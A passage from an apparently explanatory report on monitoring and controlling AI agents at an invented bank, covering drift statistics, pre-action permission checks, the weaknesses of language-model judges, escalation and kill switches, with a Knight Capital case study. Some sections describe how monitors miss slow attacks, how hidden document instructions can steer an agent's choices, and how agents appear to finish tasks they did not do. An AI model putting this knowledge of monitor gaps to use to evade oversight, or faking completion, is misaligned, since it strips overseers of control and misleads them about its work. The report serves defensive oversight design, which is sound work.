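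According to Wang and Xie, CUSUM's main weakness is that it needs exact distributions for both the old and new behaviour. The baseline rate here is known only to within 0.1 percentage point. If the true rate at approval was 0.6% rather than 0.5%, false alarms would come about every six days instead of every 16.

The choice of *p₁* can also leave a smaller change undetected. With the steps above, the total tends to climb only when the rate exceeds 0.91%. If the rate rose to 0.75% and stayed there, the agent would decide five extra cases a day without evidence, but the total would keep falling back to zero. Wang and Xie describe running several CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned to a different change. A second CUSUM tuned to 0.75%, with a threshold of 3, would detect that rise in about 3,800 cases, or two days. It would also add about one false alarm every 17 days.

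### Many measures and constant checking

The bank will want to watch far more than one measure. If it applied this CUSUM to 40 measures that all behaved like the use of evidence, it would get two or three false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. To get back to one false alarm every 16 days for the whole set, the bank would have to raise each threshold from 5 to about 8.7, which would increase detection time from seven hours to 14. The bank can avoid part of this delay by setting alarms on only a few measures that indicate harm and keeping the rest for analysts to consult after an alarm.

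Repeatedly checking one measure also makes false alarms more likely. A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. An analyst who ran the test on each day's cases for 90 days would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the agent never changed.

Xie recommends tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes one that multiplies likelihood ratios. For the dispute agent, the analyst would start at 1, multiply by 3 for every case without evidence and by 0.98995 for every other case, and raise an alarm if the running total reaches 100. If the rate of cases without evidence is still 0.5%, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, even if the analyst checks after every case for years.

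The product is slow to detect a late change because, unlike the CUSUM total, it has no floor and shrinks towards zero while the agent behaves well. If the rate rose after 10,000 good cases, the product would take nearly 7,000 cases to get back to 1 and around 700 more to reach 100, or almost four days in total.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* deals with this by combining tests that start at different times. The bank could start a new test every day for 90 days and give each a weight of 1/90. A single test would then have to reach 9,000 to raise the alarm on its own. If the rate rises as that test begins, this takes about 1,400 cases, or 17 hours. The chance of any false alarm during the quarter remains at most 1%.

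A CUSUM with a threshold of 10 is as fast in this example, with roughly a 4% chance of a false alarm in 90 days. The newer test mainly offers a firm guarantee that the bank can state to an examiner, though the guarantee still depends on an accurate baseline.

### Related cases, late outcomes and small groups

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, but claims often arrive in groups. If a merchant's document system fails and five of its customers' claims come in one after another, the total increases by 5.49 and the CUSUM raises an alarm, even though the agent has not changed.

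Counting each merchant at most once a day would prevent this alarm, but it would also slow detection of drift that affects only a few large merchants. The bank could instead shuffle the baseline records in whole-day blocks, which keeps most related claims together, then run the CUSUM on them and find the threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. This requires several weeks of records from one release, and the higher threshold delays detection.

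Late and missing outcomes are a harder problem, because the bank may never learn whether a refund was right. The process measures in the table help because they are available as soon as a run ends. But an agent can open every file and still misjudge what it reads, so staff have to decide some cases again. If they checked 50 random cases a day and the share of wrong decisions rose from 2% to 6%, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would detect the rise after about 150 checked cases, or three days. It would raise a false alarm about once every five months. At five minutes a case, the checks would take a little over four hours of staff time a day.

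Every test takes longer to detect drift in small customer groups. If 40 of the day's 2,000 claims come from customers who write poor English, the CUSUM for evidence still needs about 610 of their cases, which takes 15 days instead of seven hours. A threshold of 3 would shorten this to eight days, with a false alarm every 88 days. If the bank monitored 20 groups of this size, it would get a false alarm every four or five days.

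Merging small groups gives faster results but can hide harm to one of them. The bank can also test for unequal treatment directly, by writing the same claim in fluent English and in broken English and running each version through the agent many times. This doesn't depend on how many customers write in broken English, but it covers only the differences that the testers thought of.

### Gradual drift and moving baselines

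Some monitoring systems compare an agent's latest behaviour with that of recent weeks, which avoids alarms when conditions change for good reasons. One way to do this is with a control chart, which plots a measure over time between two limits, usually a set number of standard deviations above and below its average. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), which Xie cites on this problem, compares fixed limits with limits recalculated from a moving window, and shows what a bank would lose by using the moving window.

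Helm and colleagues show mathematically that if behaviour shifts and stays shifted, an alarm is no more likely than before the shift once the window contains only new data. With a 30-day window, the dispute agent's 1.5% would become the baseline after 30 days. They show that the same applies to a CUSUM with a moving baseline, although it keeps any evidence it gathered while the window was filling with new data.

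They also simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from each other's answers. With fixed limits, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. Letting the limits move avoided most of these alarms. They then simulated an attack in which one agent gave false answers, at a rate that rose to 75% over either 100 or 800 rounds. With a window of 200 rounds, the chart clearly detected the fast change. With limits five standard deviations wide, the slow change looked almost the same as no attack.

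Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. The evidence is still limited. The 100 repeated simulations of each condition used a simple formula in place of the language model, and the charts placed each round using data from later rounds, which a live monitor would not have.

The dilemma is less severe for the dispute agent because it is not supposed to learn between releases. The bank can therefore keep the agent's baseline fixed and accept some false alarms when the mix of claims changes. An agent with a memory would be harder to monitor because some of its changes would be improvements.

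Even with a fixed baseline, detecting gradual drift requires a sensitive test. If the share of cases without evidence grew by a tenth each month, it would not pass 0.91%, the level at which the first CUSUM begins to climb, until the seventh month. That CUSUM would have little chance of raising a timely alarm before then. The CUSUM tuned to 0.75% begins to climb at 0.62%, which the share would pass in the third month.

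### Replaying fixed test cases

The bank can replay its prepared claims every day to separate a change in the agent from a change in the customers. Helm and colleagues use a form of this method. They put a fixed set of questions to each agent at every point in time, average the embeddings of its answers and measure how far the average has moved.

Borderline claims are far more useful than typical ones for monitoring the agent's use of evidence. On a typical claim, the agent opens the evidence 99.5% of the time and would probably still do so after the change, so testing it reveals almost nothing. Suppose testers find 50 claims on which the approved agent skips the evidence in 40% of runs. Running each claim once a day would add only 2.5% to the agent's workload. Chance moves the daily share by about seven percentage points, so a rise to 60% would be noticeable within a day.

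To keep the comparison fair, the bank should replay the claims with stored tool results and without adding them to the agent's memory. This replay tests the model, the instructions and the orchestration, but it would miss a fault in a live tool. The set also becomes less representative as customers bring new kinds of claims. The bank can add new claims each quarter, but it should keep the old ones so that it can still make comparisons with the approved agent.

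Cheaper tests look only for a change in the model. The one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth the cost of earlier methods. The drawback is that a change that small may not alter any decision. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* also tests only whether the model is the same, not whether it still decides claims correctly.

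If the bank uses an open-weight model through a hosting company, it can also compare the service with its own copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that compares one answer per question from the hosted model with many from the local copy. It also considers a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a different model, a substitution that a handful of test questions could easily miss. The bank cannot use this test on closed models because it cannot get a copy to compare.

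### How well published detectors work

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports one of the larger tests of CUSUM alarms on agents, with 2,823 runs. The detector learns what healthy runs look like from their text, the model's certainty about its words, and data such as tool errors and delays. It then adds up how surprising the steps in a new run are. It is designed to catch individual runs that go wrong rather than lasting drift, but a bank could track the rate of alarms over time to check for drift.

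Its success depended heavily on the type of failure. Across different sets of runs, it caught 48–100% of agents stuck in loops but at most 20% of those that had received the wrong document. It caught 66–86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of five sets, but every detector that relied on surprising steps missed slow changes. Such detectors would probably also miss the dispute agent's gradual neglect of evidence, because each run looks normal.

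The detector also needed separate training for each agent. Dubey measured accuracy with the same pairwise comparison that banks use for ranking power, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on one model's runs scored 0.527 on another model doing the same tasks and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After training on the second model's own runs, it scored 0.885. This supports measuring a new live baseline after every change of language model.

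A good ranking score doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. On 1,882 runs from another research project, the detector had a ranking score of 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of the failures with a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs.

Fixed checks did better than statistical detection where they applied. In one comparison, the detector caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs. At that rate, the dispute agent would produce around 350 false alarms a day. A program that recalculated totals from the tool results caught 60% with no false alarms, and 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. These tasks had totals and required calls that a program could verify, which favoured the fixed checks. The bank should still use such checks wherever it can state a rule, and keep statistical detection for choices the rules leave open.

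Nautilus Compass, the detector for coding agents mentioned earlier, looks for "persona drift", such as an agent forgetting a user's instructions in a long session. It compares each user message with reference sentences that describe good and bad ways of working. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. A low score triggers a warning to the agent.

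Wang reports an accuracy of 0.92, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, for 100 invented messages that had already been used to improve the detector. The score was 0.84 before Wang studied the detector's mistakes on these messages and added ten similar examples to the reference sentences. In the paper's summary, Wang also claims 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions. That would be much better evidence, but the section on that test contains no results, only a note that the figures will follow.

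The detector would also measure the wrong thing for the invented bank's dispute agent, because it scores what the user writes rather than what the agent does. It would compare customers' claims with the reference sentences, so it could report drift when only the customers' writing had changed. If the agent stopped opening evidence while the claims stayed the same, the score would not change.

Wang also tested whether the warnings improved behaviour, using 20 messages and six language models. The average score for safe behaviour rose from 0.830 to 0.840, which could easily be chance. Of four types of behaviour, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, from 0.800 to 0.871, and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four behaviours. The tool includes reference sentences for finance, but software engineers wrote them, and Wang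 advises users to have experts review them before use.

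## Checking individual actions before they take effect

The invented bank's drift alarm takes about seven hours to detect that the dispute agent has tripled the share of cases it decides without evidence. The agent posts more than 400 credits in that time. The bank can tolerate this delay for repeated small losses, but not for a single large mistake. One case without evidence adds 1.10 to a running total that triggers the alarm at 5, so it cannot set off the alarm on its own. The ledger also posts each credit about a second after the agent requests it.

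Ordinary technical monitoring isn't enough to catch wrong actions, because an agent that credits the wrong customers may still respond quickly and report no errors. According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework identifies a risk that conventional technology controls may miss: agents that stay operational while taking unauthorised actions.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts before or during an action, from oversight, which mostly examines actions afterwards. An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a control. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who judges each action in real time. The bank can enforce defined limits because the agent's request is only text until the tool software acts on it. Other software can examine a request such as "credit $640" and refuse it before it becomes a ledger entry.

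The bank can run six kinds of check at that point, listed here from strictest to loosest:

| Check | Can stop | Misses | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission for the action | A change of address | A permitted credit on a false claim | Under a millisecond |
| Amount and recipient | A credit of $6,400 instead of $640 | The right amount for the wrong reason | A few milliseconds |
| Sequence | A credit before its approval | A bad decision reached in the right order | Tens of milliseconds |
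| Hourly total | A burst of credits | A slow leak | Tens of milliseconds |
| Anomaly score | Odd credits that no rule describes | Harm that looks ordinary | Up to hundreds of milliseconds, plus any wait for a person |
| Language-model judge | Some errors that only a reader would notice | Varies widely | Several seconds |

The delays are assumptions for the invented bank. They roughly match those in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which gives microseconds for a check against a fixed table of rules and tens to hundreds of milliseconds for one that depends on context. According to the paper, the slower checks are a bottleneck for agents that make hundreds of calls per session, and attackers can exploit the usual shortcuts, such as skipping checks on calls that seem harmless.

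The dispute agent doesn't need those shortcuts. A 200-millisecond check on each of eight calls adds 1.6 seconds to a case, which a customer waiting for a refund would not notice. An agent that approved card payments at a shop till would have much less time for checks.

### Permissions and fixed rules

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a permission check as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

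Here *T* is the tool call with its details, *P* is a "passport" listing the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and *Π* is the set of rules. The function returns a decision *D* (allow, deny or escalate) and a signed log entry *L*. It uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same decision. If the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable, the function denies the call.

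Denying by default suits refunds, because an hour's outage only makes some customers wait. It would be much less suitable for an agent that blocks stolen cards, since every denied block leaves a thief with a working card. The bank has to decide for each action whether it is worse to deny it or to let it through unchecked.

Narrow permissions prevent more improper actions than broad ones. If the dispute agent has standing permission to credit any account, it can pay the wrong customer. The bank could instead issue a permission that covers one credit to one account for one claim and expires after ten minutes. The agent could still pay a customer who made a dishonest claim.

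Fixed rules compare the details of the request with facts on record. For example, the credit must go to the account that made the disputed payment and must not exceed that payment. These rules work only if the facts come from somewhere other than the agent, so the software should look up the payment in the card system. If the agent misreads $640 as $6,400 and the rule takes the size of the payment from the agent's request, a $6,400 credit will pass.

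### Rules on sequence

A sequence rule needs a record of what has already happened on the case. The state scheme described earlier keeps this record, and it makes credits above $500 available to the agent only once the record shows an approval. Szpruch and colleagues give other rules of this type, such as a ban on any write action after the software has flagged sensitive data.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested fixed rules on a simulated refund desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program inserted one fault into each of 300 copies. Eight rules caught all 200 faults of four types, including refunds issued without the required eligibility check and refunds of the wrong amount. They raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. They caught none of the other 100 faults, in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the refund policy, or added an invented promise to its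 reply.

Mohammadi later tried a rule that required the expected sequence of calls, and it caught all 50 of the swapped lookups. But when an actual language model did the work, the new rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed. This is a good reason to write sequence rules as specific prohibitions, such as "no credit before approval", rather than prescribe the whole sequence, since an agent does nothing wrong by reading the account before the claim.

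### Hourly limits and anomaly scores

The OCC's framework mentions rate limits and circuit breakers among the controls for agents, according to Greenberg Traurig. A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time, and a circuit breaker halts an activity that crosses a set threshold.

Suppose the dispute agent normally posts 60 credits an hour, averaging $150, for a total of $9,000. The bank sets a limit of $15,000. If a fault made every credit $500, the agent would reach the limit in half an hour. If the fault also made it post ten credits a minute, it would reach the limit in three minutes, but the bank would still lose at most $15,000 before the credits stopped.

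The limit should cover the last 60 minutes rather than each clock hour, or the agent could post $15,000 at 9:59 and another $15,000 at 10:01. The ledger also has to reserve each amount as it checks the request. If two requests for $400 arrive together when the total is $14,400, each would pass separately, but together they would exceed the limit. The bank can't save time by reusing an earlier decision, because every credit changes the total. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that authorises agents' actions, allows a stored decision to be reused only while the rules and the relevant facts are unchanged.

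An hourly limit does not stop small, steady losses. Twenty wrong refunds a day at $150 each cost the bank $3,000, but that averages only $125 an hour.

An anomaly score measures how unusual an action is compared with past actions. It might flag a run of credits to accounts opened last week, even if no rule covers new accounts. But most credits that look unusual are harmless. Suppose 5 of the day's 1,430 credits are wrong, and the score flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 32 credits, only four of them wrong. The bank should therefore hold flagged credits for a person to review rather than refuse them automatically, and it needs enough staff to handle the alerts.

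### Why instructions and judges are weak controls

A bank can also write its rules into the agent's instructions, or use a second language model to judge each action. Szpruch and colleagues argue that neither provides binding control. Nothing forces the model to follow its instructions, and Chen's tests showed that a rule can also be lost when software summarises a long session.

Szpruch and colleagues raise a different objection to language-model judges. A judge assesses whether an output looks reasonable and fits its context, but a bank often needs to know whether a number or an approval is correct. Both the agent and the judge can therefore miss a mistake that is fluently worded.

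In one example, an agent drafting a credit memo double-counts EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82. This ratio is the number of times a company's earnings would cover its debt costs. Both figures are plausible for a healthy company, so the judge passes the memo.

They do not give the underlying accounts, but counting all the earnings twice would have produced 3.64, so the agent must have counted only some of them twice. For example, the company might have earned $18.2 million and owed $10 million in interest, and the agent might have counted one division's $10 million twice. If the bank required a ratio of at least 2, this mistake would turn a refusal into an approval.

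In Szpruch and colleagues' governed version, a calculator recomputes the ratio by a fixed formula, and the agent cannot draft the memo until its own figure matches the result. This works only if the calculator takes its inputs from the accounts. If the agent supplies earnings of $28.2 million instead, the calculator will return 2.82 and the figures will match. The example therefore depends heavily on their requirement that exact values come from registers whose integrity the bank has verified.

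They also correctly claim that a hidden instruction in a document cannot change the permitted moves, but it can still influence which one the agent chooses. If a document persuades the dispute agent to refund $480 on a false claim, the refund breaks no rule on amount or sequence.

### How accurate judges are

Szpruch and colleagues report no measurements of judges, and they cite a paper Sudjianto co-wrote for the claim that judges fail to detect plausible errors. Other researchers have measured judges' accuracy, with very mixed results.

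In Mohammadi's study, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on what it read. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four fault types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of the 100 correct runs. It caught the swapped policy lookups that the eight rules had missed.

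The same judge did badly when checking the reply itself. The faults included four invented promises, and the judge caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. An even smaller model flagged every correct run. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one might do better. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or 72 false alarms a day across the dispute agent's 2,000 daily cases.

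*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that wrongly flagged many instances as violations, the opposite error from the judge in the credit-memo example. The simulated airline agent had 20 rules, and a language model judged compliance with four of them. Two of the researchers labelled 208 instances by hand and agreed on 207. Of those, the judge flagged 159 as violations and the researchers only 42. The judge caught 38 of the 42, but about three-quarters of its flags were false. For the rule that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, every flag was false.

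A payment check with those error rates would wrongly hold more than 1,000 of the dispute agent's 1,430 daily credits. The confirmation rule closely resembles "no credit before approval", a rule that simple software can check exactly.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a model to play customers who provoke violations, rewarding it partly on the judge's verdicts. During one training run, the judge's flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed-rule check found no violation in any of them. The model had learned to trigger the judge without making the agent skip confirmation. Dishonest customers who can try repeatedly might instead find wording that gets a bad refund past a judge, although the study did not test this.

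Newer and larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with human reviewers on 30 runs from one benchmark. The committee agreed with the humans on 24 runs, or 80%, but found only one of the five violations the humans had marked. Five violations are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, a bank should not accept 80% agreement as evidence that a judge works, since a judge that passed all 30 runs would have agreed with the humans on 25, or 83%.

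*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell agents that had finished a task from agents that only appeared to have finished. Even with the full task specification, none of the five models used as judges scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success, whether or not the agent had changed anything. This is the clearest support for the claim that judges mistake plausible results for correct ones, though newer models have since overtaken some of those tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

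A judge can also notice a problem without stopping anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's deployed food-ordering agent, using generated conversations. In one batch, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automated gate stopped none of them. The judge had often written notes about such problems, but it could file them only under intent, brand voice or personalisation. In a larger set of conversations, it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under brand voice. The gate ignored all three categories and failed a conversation only when the agent gave no response or broke a hard-coded condition.

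These studies support Szpruch and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their explanation. Language-model judges sometimes detect process errors, and one that checks every step can catch problems the rules miss. But their accuracy varies so much with the model, the wording and the input that a bank cannot assume a judge will be reliable on the bank's own cases. Greenberg Traurig report that the OCC lists such judges among testing methods. Testing is a safer use for them than authorising payments.

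The invented bank could still use a judge during a run if the judge can only hold payments, not release them. For example, the judge could look for threats to sue that the agent has overlooked. If the judge misses one, the bank is no worse off than it would be without the judge, provided nobody has relaxed another check because the judge was there.

### When every step is allowed

Suppose a customer buys a $1,960 camera and the shop splits the price into four card payments of $490. She then opens four claims, saying in each that the goods never arrived. The dispute agent handles each claim in a new session and refunds all four, although the camera did arrive.

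All four credits pass the checks. The agent has permission to post them, each amount matches the disputed payment, and none needs approval because none exceeds $500. Their total is far below the hourly limit of $15,000. Each looks like an ordinary refund when the judge checks one case at a time. Adding up the credits per claim doesn't help either, because each claim has only one.

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study actions like these, which look valid but break a policy because the agent cannot see the deciding facts. Their software works out what the organisation's records would look like after a proposed action, then checks those records before allowing the action. For the second camera claim, the records would show a customer with $980 in recent credits and no approval.

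Their software reached 93% accuracy on labelled runs from five leading models, but did worse on some kinds of violation. Both researchers work at the software company Atlassian and designed the test themselves. The result also depends on the checker having the relevant records. At a bank, these may be spread across card, account and complaints systems, and connecting those systems could be most of the work.

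The invented bank could require approval once a customer's credits exceed $500 in 30 days. The agent would then pay the first $490, and a person would see the second claim before the agent paid any more. But the fraudster could use four customers' names with one delivery address, so the bank would also need totals by address and merchant. Each extra total would also flag honest customers, such as a family that lost several tickets when a concert promoter went bankrupt. If 3% of credits needed approval for this reason, staff would have about 43 more cases a day, or about three and a half hours of work at five minutes each.

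Lowering the limit to $400 would mostly lead people to claim $390 instead. It would be better to keep the limit and also send a random 5% of smaller refunds for approval, so that claims below the limit might still be checked. The chance of selecting at least one claim is only 19% across four claims, but 87% across 40.

### Several agents

Banks may divide a case among several agents, for example one that reads the claim, one that decides and one that pays. This can improve safety because the reading agent is exposed to whatever customers and merchants write, while the paying agent needs only a claim number, an amount and an approval reference. A hidden instruction in a merchant's file then has no direct route to the paying agent.

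Text from a customer can still influence a payment indirectly when separate agents read messages, decide on credits and pay them. Suppose a customer falsely writes "your supervisor already agreed to this", and the reading agent summarises it as "supervisor agreed". The deciding agent treats the summary as fact and asks the paying agent for $640. Each agent has used only its own tools and followed its own instructions. The software that posts credits will block the payment only if it checks the approval system instead of relying on the summary.

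Setting limits for each agent creates a similar gap. The dispute agent might refund a $490 payment while a goodwill agent credits the same customer $490 for the same complaint. Both amounts are below the $500 limit, but the customer has received $980 for a $490 loss. Three agents with hourly limits of $15,000 each can also pay out a total of $45,000 in an hour. The bank should therefore apply limits to the payment, the customer and its total exposure, and count credits from every agent towards them.

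An agent also should not gain authority by passing a task to another agent. If the reading agent is not allowed to issue refunds, its request should not become valid just because the paying agent is allowed to. The payment software needs to check who started the task and whether each agent in the chain had the right to pass it on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* classifies this as one of the slower, context-dependent checks.

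### Keeping the checker independent

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the dispute agent decides 2% of its 2,000 daily cases wrongly, which is 40 cases. A checker that misses 10% of these errors lets four through. A checker that uses the same model as the agent might misread documents in the same way and miss 60% of the errors, which would let 24 through.

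Repeated answers from the same model are not independent checks. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking a majority vote of three answers from the step-checking judge instead of using a single answer. Using models from different suppliers may not be enough either, since the committee that missed four of five violations combined models from three companies. A fixed rule applied to the ledger is much more independent, because a persuasive document can't change how it adds up credits.

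Independence also depends on who controls the check. For critical agents, Szpruch and colleagues want separate roles to handle approval and execution, sometimes with two independent approvals. At the invented bank, card operations should not be able to raise the $500 limit or switch off a rule to clear a backlog. The agent's account should also have no other route to the ledger, because the agent could use it to post a credit unchecked.

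## Escalating alarms and stopping an agent

Escalation means passing a case or an alarm to a person with the authority to decide what to do about it. Checks on single actions often lead to escalation because a flagged credit may be sound. Drift alarms often do too, because some occur by chance. The number of alerts people can handle therefore limits how sensitive a bank can make its monitoring.

### The daily alert load

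The invented dispute agent makes 16,000 tool calls a day. Suppose 0.1% of them are improper, for example because the agent opened the wrong customer's record, and that a monitor catches 90% of the improper calls and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. That monitor would be more accurate than many published detectors and judges.

| | Calls a day | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improper calls | 16 | 14.4 |
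| Proper calls | 15,984 | 159.8 |
| Total | 16,000 | 174.2 |

Only about 8% of the 174 daily alerts are real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 29 hours a day, which is almost four people's full-time work. Most of the alerts are false because the monitor wrongly flags 1% of proper calls, and there are 999 proper calls for every improper one. The share of alerts that are real falls as the agent improves. If only 0.05% of calls were improper, the monitor would still raise 167 alerts a day, and 4% of them would be real.

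One reviewer can handle 48 alerts in an eight-hour day. To leave room for all 14.4 real alerts, the bank would have to cut false alarms to about 34 a day, or 0.2% of legitimate calls.

The usual way to do this is to raise the monitor's threshold, but the monitor then misses more improper calls. Suppose the higher threshold catches only 60% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other calls. The monitor raises about 42 alerts, and the reviewer can check them all in seven hours and find nearly ten improper calls. With the original threshold, a reviewer who picked 48 of the 174 alerts at random would find about four. The higher threshold is better for this bank because the bank can't act on alerts that nobody has time to read.

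The bank can also decide which alerts need prompt attention. The agent posts about 1,430 credits and writes at most 2,000 letters a day, and these are the only calls with effects outside the bank's own records. At the original 1% rate of wrong flags, they would produce about 34 wrong flags a day, so one reviewer would still have time for the real alerts. Software can check most of the other calls by fixed rules, for example by comparing customer numbers, and staff can review a sample of the remaining alerts later.

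The agent also runs at night, when the reviewer is off duty. An alert at five past five in the afternoon may wait almost 16 hours. If the software has held the credit, the customer gets an answer the next morning. Otherwise, the ledger posted the credit about a second after the agent requested it, and the reviewer can only repair the damage. Someone therefore needs to be on call at night to respond to alarms that require stopping the agent.

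### What makes a reviewer's approval meaningful

According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC suggests that effective review may depend on four things: the reviewer's expertise, the information on the screen, the capacity to do the work, and the authority to refuse or change an action or to stop the agent. Monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene may also undermine oversight. Steptoe make a related point, that merely designating a reviewer may not be enough. For the $640 refund on the desk that never arrived, the four requirements might mean the following:

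| What the approver needs | In the desk case |
| --- | --- |
| Expertise | Knows that the policy treats a parcel delivered to the wrong address as undelivered |
| Information | Sees the delivery confirmation and the customer's address, as well as the agent's summary |
| Capacity | Has five minutes for the case and no target that rewards faster approvals |
| Authority | Can refuse the refund or pause the agent without asking a manager |

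These are supervisors' and lawyers' judgements about sound practice, not measurements of how many errors a busy reviewer misses. Careful people can be very consistent when they have time. The two researchers who checked the simulated airline agent by hand disagreed only once, but they were looking for violations and had no customers waiting, so their result is weak evidence of how a bank employee would perform near the end of a shift.

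Results are likely to be worse under load. Suppose 100 of the dispute agent's refunds a day exceed $500. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes one person slightly more than eight hours. To review 200 in eight hours, that person can spend only 2.4 minutes on each. The easiest way to save time is to trust the agent's recommendation, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

The habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. A reviewer who dismissed all 174 alerts unread would be right about 92% of the time. If careful approvers reject 3% of refunds, a colleague who approves everything will agree with them on the other 97%. Long runs of approvals tell the bank more. A careful approver would go through 100 refunds without a rejection only about 5% of the time, so such a run is worth checking, but it isn't proof of carelessness. In a team of 20 careful approvers, at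 least one would probably have such a run by chance.

The bank can also make it harder to approve a request without looking at it. The approval screen could show the documents first and ask for the delivery postcode before it reveals the agent's recommendation. This takes time, so it suits large refunds better than routine alerts. If the approver doesn't answer, the software should keep holding the credit. If requests counted as approved after an hour, credits would go through unreviewed whenever the team was overloaded.

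### Levels of response

Stopping the whole agent for every alarm would be far too disruptive. The CUSUM for the use of evidence gives a false alarm roughly every 16 days, so a bank that paused the agent each time would do so about 23 times a year for nothing. The invented bank could use six levels instead:

| Response | Example | Who decides | How fast | What restores normal service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
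| Log | The agent looks up the policy twice | Software | At once | Nothing to restore |
| Review later | A permitted refund of $490 | An analyst in card operations | Within two working days | The analyst closes the alert |
| Hold the case | An unusual credit to a new account | Software holds it and a reviewer decides | Hold at once, answer by the next working day | The reviewer releases the credit or takes over the case |
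| Narrow permissions | The drift alarm for the use of evidence | The duty manager in card operations | Within an hour | The model risk team accepts an explanation backed by tests |
| Pause | Credits reach the hourly limit of $15,000 | Software, or anyone on duty | Seconds for software, minutes for a person | Card operations and the model risk team both agree |
| Shut down | The ledger contains credits that are missing from the audit trail | The head of card operations or of security | Within 15 minutes, with the agent already paused | The bank approves a new release |

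Narrowing permissions suits the drift alarm well. The duty manager can set the payment software to reject any credit on a case where the agent hasn't opened the merchant's evidence. The agent then has to do about 30 extra lookups a day if the alarm is genuine, and fewer if it is false. The restriction also works before anybody knows the cause. If the evidence system has been timing out, the affected cases wait until it recovers, as the bank would want.

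Other restrictions take much more staff time. If the manager required approval for every credit, staff would have 1,430 to review each day, or about 119 hours of work. Few banks could find 15 people for that at an hour's notice. The bank should therefore work out beforehand which restrictions it has enough staff to impose.

Pausing an agent should need less authority than restarting it. An unnecessary one-hour pause delays about 83 cases, while waiting an hour to pause a faulty agent could cost the bank up to $15,000. If staff need a manager's permission to pause, some of them will wait for it. A growing queue will put card operations under pressure to restart the agent, so a second team should first have to agree that somebody has found and fixed the fault.

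Banks may not be well prepared for the more drastic levels. In a June 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey cited by the vendor CIMCON, 72% of 230 banking professionals named kill-switch protocols or regulatory reporting of AI failures as their least-prepared area. CIMCON overstates this result when it concludes that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a faulty model or explain the failure to a regulator, because the figure combines two subjects and a bank's weakest area may still be adequate. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that US examiners already ask about kill switches in routine examinations.

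### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because its staff could not quickly stop an automated trading system. The system was conventional software, but much of what went wrong could also happen with an agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the events in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

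Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had turned this function on, so new orders that reached the eighth server activated the old function. It had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 without testing the function again. The server therefore kept sending small orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

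From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the router and named an error in the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of orders from the router and over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

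Unlike the dispute agent's 174 alerts, all 97 of the Knight emails resulted from a real fault, so reducing false alarms would not have helped. The emails went to a group, and Knight had made nobody responsible for acting on them. This corresponds to the "log" level in the table of responses, but the emails should have led someone to check the router before the market opened.

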